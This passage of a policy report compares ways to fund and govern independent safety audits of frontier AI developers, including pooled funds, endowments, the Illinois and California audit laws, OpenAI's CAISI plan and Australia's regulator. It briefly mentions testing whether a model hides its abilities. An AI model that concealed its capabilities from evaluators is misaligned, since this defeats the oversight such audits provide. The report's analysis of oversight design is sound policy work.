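The small number of funders adds to that pressure. If the three founders split the cost equally, each could remove a third of SAFA's income by leaving. Losing a typical member would barely reduce FINRA's income. INPO also has few funders, but they stay because they need insurance.

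Nuclear operators also share the cost of one another's accidents, and none of the AI plans includes anything similar. AI developers have some reason to watch each other, since a serious accident at one might lead the government to restrict them all. But this incentive is weaker than shared liability, because a developer can also profit from a competitor's trouble. When Anthropic had to switch off its best models in June, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google.

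## Alternatives: independent funding, licensed auditors and public regulators

Several alternative designs would depend less on developers' goodwill than SAFA would. Some would change the source of funding, some would change who chooses or licenses the auditors, and others would give the job to a public body.

### Splitting the work so that the money matters less

Developer funding does more harm in some parts of the work than in others, so Nguyen and colleagues would separate the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", from the test equipment and the evaluations. Only funders outside the industry could pay for the specifications. Developers would pay for shared test equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. One suggestion is to pair RAND, a research institute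 with decades of experience in classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The split looks affordable because writing specifications costs much less than testing models. The radiation commission issues its advice on less than £1 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million. A foundation or a modest public grant could probably cover the cost of writing specifications. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the money, and a single foundation could withdraw it as easily as a single developer could.

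If developers paid for the equipment, they would also keep some influence, because evaluators tend to measure what their equipment can measure. For example, if developers funded software for testing whether a model can hack, but nothing for testing whether it hides its abilities, the specification might require a test that nobody can run. Letting the evaluators decide what to build would reduce this problem.

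Access is the other weak point. Companies now grant it one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single multi-year agreement that covers both money and access, including access to models that a developer uses only internally. A developer that changed its mind would have to break a contract, which is more conspicuous than declining the next request. But the proposal includes no penalty for breaking the contract.

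Licensed auditors would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a model at one point in time, since models change between tests. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, their certificate would not show that a given model was safe. Outsiders would learn more from certification if the required procedures included tests that a model had to pass.

Their plan also deals with secrecy, which most of the others ignore. Attackers might want to steal a report that explains how a model can disable a power grid. The plan therefore calls for public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for cleared officials. It would set the boundaries between these at the start, because secrecy tends to spread when its limits are undefined, and a government could then hide an embarrassing result by classifying it.

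### A common fund that chooses the assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay for assessments but not choose the assessors. Each company would put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels of the time, a leading company would have paid between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditor.

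The fund would select and pay the assessors, and would rotate them so that none grew too close to one developer. Developers could then not seek out a lenient certifier, as Lerner and Tirole's theory predicts they otherwise would. Assessors would have to satisfy the fund to get more work.

Anyone seeking influence would then have reason to focus on the fund's managers. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. However, they would ask the Frontier Model Forum, which developers govern, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so the founders could shape the fund before its independent managers arrived.

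A fund also cannot remove every financial tie. Many skilled testers come from AI companies and often hold shares that they cannot sell for years. A tester whose savings depend on a developer's share price has a reason to judge that developer leniently, even when the fund pays for the testing. Excluding all such people could leave too few testers.

The formula would also need revising, because it ties contributions to capital spending. A developer that builds its own data centres has very high capital spending, while one that rents computers may record much of the cost as a running expense and pay far less into the fund. Revenue or computing use would be a fairer basis.

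Most importantly, the contributions are voluntary, so a developer could still stop paying after a bad assessment.

### Why three payers keep leverage under a levy

A legislature could make the contributions compulsory, as Congress did for accounting standards. But thousands of companies pay the accounting levy, while only a handful might pay a levy on frontier developers.

Suppose the law requires three developers to fund a body that spends $100 million a year, each in proportion to its revenue. Their annual revenues are $70 billion, $65 billion and $15 billion, or $150 billion in total. The largest therefore pays 70/150 of the budget, or about $47 million, and the others pay about $43 million and $10 million.

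The largest developer still has a strong reason to lobby for a smaller budget. A one-fifth cut would save it $9.3 million a year, whereas a company that paid 1% of the levy would save only $200,000. It also needs just one ally to represent companies that pay 90% of the levy when officials review the budget.

It could also challenge its bill in court. If the judge let it withhold payment during the case, the body would lose almost half its income and might have to lay off staff before the ruling.

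Financial trouble at one developer would also affect the others. If the largest went bankrupt and the body kept its full budget, the formula would raise the second developer's bill from $43 million to $81 million and the third's from $10 million to $19 million. Both would then want a smaller body. The law could fix the rate instead of the budget, which would keep the surviving developers' bills the same but leave the body with $53 million.

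The table shows what several remedies would achieve if the largest developer stopped paying and the other payers' bills stayed the same.

| Arrangement | Largest payer's share | After the largest developer stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levy alone | 47% | Income falls to $53 million at once |
| Levy and a $100 million reserve | 47% | Full budget for about 26 months |
| Levy paid two years ahead | 47% | Full budget for 24 months |
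| Levy and one government paying 32% | 32% | Income falls to $68 million |
| Levy and two governments paying 24% each | 24% | Income falls to $76 million |

Two years of funding, held in reserve or paid in advance, would outlast many lawsuits, though perhaps not a long campaign to change the law. A reserve is slow to build, since adding a fifth to every bill would raise $100 million only after five years. The legislature would also have to let the body save money, which the accounting levy largely prevents.

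In this example, money from a single government can lower the largest funder's share to 32% but no further. If the government paid less, the largest developer's share would be higher, and if it paid more, the government would itself become the largest funder. Adding a second government helps because neither could then do as much damage alone. Extending the levy to hundreds of large business customers would have a similar effect without relying on politicians, but the levy would be harder to collect.

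Independent funding does not guarantee access to models. A developer can pay its fees and still refuse to hand over its next model, so the law would need to make access compulsory too.

### An endowment that donors cannot take back

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that AI companies make a single gift of $250 million to an irrevocable trust with an independent board. The companies would then have no funding left to withdraw. The trust would yield about $12 million a year, enough for 14 resident scholars and a visitor programme.

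The scholars would study whether and how to govern AI development, rather than write standards or test models. Their work would include assessing each year whether developers' safety frameworks actually restrain their behavior, and analyzing what went wrong after governance failures.

Wallsten chose this structure after looking at how other institutions lost their independence or closed. The US government changed the mission of its AI Safety Institute within two years. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though outside donors were still willing to support such work. In his view, the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely funded, became "a very well-funded conversation". He selected these cases and does not show that endowed institutes survive more often than others.

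Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, is a precedent for funding an independent body through an irrevocable trust. Meta put $280 million into the trust, which separated the board from the company's annual budget. But secure funding does not ensure that an institution will work on the most important questions. Wallsten thinks the board settled into reviewing individual posts because that was concrete and achievable.

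A body that tests models would also need a much larger endowment. At the 4.8% annual spending rate in Wallsten's plan, matching the AI Security Institute's budget would take about £1.4 billion. The income would grow only as fast as the trust's investments, and the cost of testing could rise faster. The trustees would need to check those investments too, because an ordinary share fund might hold a lot of stock in AI companies.

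His institute avoids the problem of access by studying questions that do not require a model. A standards body will eventually need access to models, however large its endowment.

An endowment also protects an institution that has stopped being useful. Wallsten wants outside reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival, and says the founders should revise or abandon the design if the institute has not informed any policy, regulation or corporate decision after five years. The trust deed would have to specify who could close the institute and where the money would go.

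### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring developers to hire auditors. Under a law the governor signed in July 2026, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The law has firmer rules on access than most of the proposals. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

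But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill as legislators passed it, says the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor therefore gets this year's fee whatever it finds, but it still has to satisfy the developer to be hired again next year. Koivula and Tlaie point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. The ban on financial interests may prevent side deals of that kind, but the auditor will still want to keep the client.

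It is also unclear what standards the auditors will apply to developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says they must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards that their profession has refined over decades, but auditors of frontier models have nothing as settled. Even OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which supports annual audits, says the audits need common standards.

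The audits mainly test whether a developer keeps its own promises, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This is an improvement, because outsiders previously had little way to check. But it could reward vagueness, since a developer that promises "appropriate testing" will almost certainly pass, while one that completes nine of the ten demanding tests it promised has broken its word.

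New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar duty, but it was dropped from the law after months of negotiation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the industry heavily influenced those negotiations.

### California registers auditors without requiring an audit

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

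The agency will judge auditors' skill and independence, but it will not write a safety standard for models. Each auditor that applies must propose its own benchmarks and methods. Two approved auditors could therefore hold the same developer to different standards, and the developer would choose between them. The developer may pay its auditor market rates, provided that no payment depends on the audit's outcome.

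The law contains some protection against a race to leniency. Approved auditors must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their methods, along with any change in funding that affects their independence. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending auditors for problems such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It must review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no fixed interval.

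Earlier drafts of the law were much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one draft would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care if someone sued it over an injury. A later draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

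Dropping the presumption gives developers less reason to hire an auditor. It also makes a lenient auditor less valuable, since a weak certificate no longer brings a strong legal defence. Dropping the commission is harder to justify, because it would have given every auditor the same standard to apply.

The second law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory from January 2029 for anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and permits reasonable payment from the company under audit.

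Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law omits this waiting period, so an auditor could accept an offer the day after signing the report. The report must list anything the auditor could not examine. This would help outsiders judge the report, but the law requires the auditor to give it only to the client.

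Auditors' fees will fund the register. State officials expected a similar scheme to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small group of specialist testers might not be able to. The law also favors licensed accountants, because it treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules.

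Illinois's first audits could begin on the day California's criteria for verifiers are due, and a year before the register becomes compulsory, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the job themselves.

Financial auditors have more support than AI auditors, from FASB's accounting rules and the PCAOB's oversight. Illinois has created demand for private AI auditors, and California has added a light version of the PCAOB's oversight, but neither state has an equivalent of FASB for AI safety. If the companies' planned authority became the main source of "widely recognized industry standards", auditors in California would have to apply its standards, which no legislator had voted on.

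### Public bodies, and what happens when they miss a deadline

A public body could write the standard, test the model and legally require access to it. Proposals for such a body differ most over whether it could also block the model's release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers an agency that can block a model's release. OpenAI proposes a weaker agency. Its plan would make CAISI permanent by statute, fund it publicly and let it certify outside assessors. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

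Under this plan, a budget cut would cause CAISI to miss more deadlines, and more models would be released without an evaluation, so a developer that disliked scrutiny would benefit from the cut. If the agency instead had to approve each model, a cut would lengthen the queue, and developers would have a reason to lobby for more staff.

Medicine offers a precedent. American drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug, and since 1992 they have paid it fees in return for faster reviews. The fees pay for reviewers whom Congress might not have funded. But the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, which gives the companies a regular chance to press for changes.

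OpenAI still has reason to worry that an understaffed agency with a veto could hold back useful models for months, including ones that help people defend themselves against hackers. As a compromise, when a review runs late, the developer could be allowed to release the model, but only to vetted customers until the agency finishes.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would fill the gap in the state laws. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before each model's release, and developers would have to give testers the access they need, MeriTalk reports.

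NIST has long experience with technical standards, but it answers to the commerce secretary, who has already redirected CAISI. A law could limit the secretary's power by giving fixed terms to the people who write the standards. OpenAI's plan would establish CAISI in law, but its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official, so much of the political control would remain.

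Australia's planned regulator would have the firmest powers of the three if parliament creates it. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A parliamentary committee sent its early advice on 12 October 2026. The government announced these six duties, which all reflect that advice, on 10 November. That was very fast, but the announcement is not binding. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier company or explained what independent evaluation will involve.

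The committee also wanted to limit how officials could use information that a company volunteers after an incident. The announcement did not mention this, although the government has agreed to explore something similar. Such limits could shorten the delay in detection, because companies would have less to fear from reporting early. They would also make it harder to punish a company for carelessness.

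A national regulator has limited leverage over a foreign developer. If Australia demanded more access than a company wanted to give, the company could keep its newest model out of the country. Keeping it out of the United States would be much harder.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who could put pressure on it | Who pays | Who does the work | Review cycle | Model access | Emergency revision |
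| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate functions | Donors behind the specifications | Outside donors for specifications, developers for equipment | Public-interest institutions, with seats for allied governments | Regular, no interval given | Multi-year agreement | None specified |
| Pooled fund | Developers that stop contributing | Developers | Assessors that the fund selects | No interval given | Necessary, but no legal power behind it | None specified |
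| Endowed institute | Hardly anyone | Developers, in one gift | About 14 scholars | Continuous research | Not needed | Does not apply, as it sets no requirements |
| California's laws | Auditors' clients | Companies under audit | Private auditors | "Regularly" for verifiers' criteria | By contract | None specified |
| Illinois's audits | Auditors' clients | Developers | Private auditors | Yearly audits | Legal duty | None reported |
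| OpenAI's plan for CAISI | Congress and the president | Taxpayers | Government staff and certified assessors | Standards updated over time | Compulsory for the most capable models | None specified |
| Cantwell's framework | Congress and the president | Not reported | NIST and independent auditors | Continuous testing | Legal duty | None reported |
| Australia's regulator | Ministers and parliament | Not announced | New regulator and AI Safety Institute | As technology changes | Legal duty, details undecided | None announced |

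The last column is the most worrying, because even if a yearly audit or continuous testing reveals a new danger quickly, somebody still has to change the requirement. Any of the designs that set requirements could fairly easily copy the fire code's temporary emergency amendments.

Some parts of these plans have more precedent than others. Compulsory levies, irrevocable trusts, client-paid audits and regulators with a veto all have long records, though client-paid auditing failed at Enron. Inspection by private associations is older still. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded a boiler inspection association, which grew into the TÜV inspection companies.

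Nobody has tried to fund AI safety specifications and test equipment from separate sources, or to tie a developer's payments to access in one contract. A pooled fund that assigns assessors to its own contributors is also untested in frontier AI. The first evidence on compulsory audits of frontier developers will come from Illinois in 2028. If every developer passes in the first year, the result will be hard to interpret, because a developer that promised very little could still pass.
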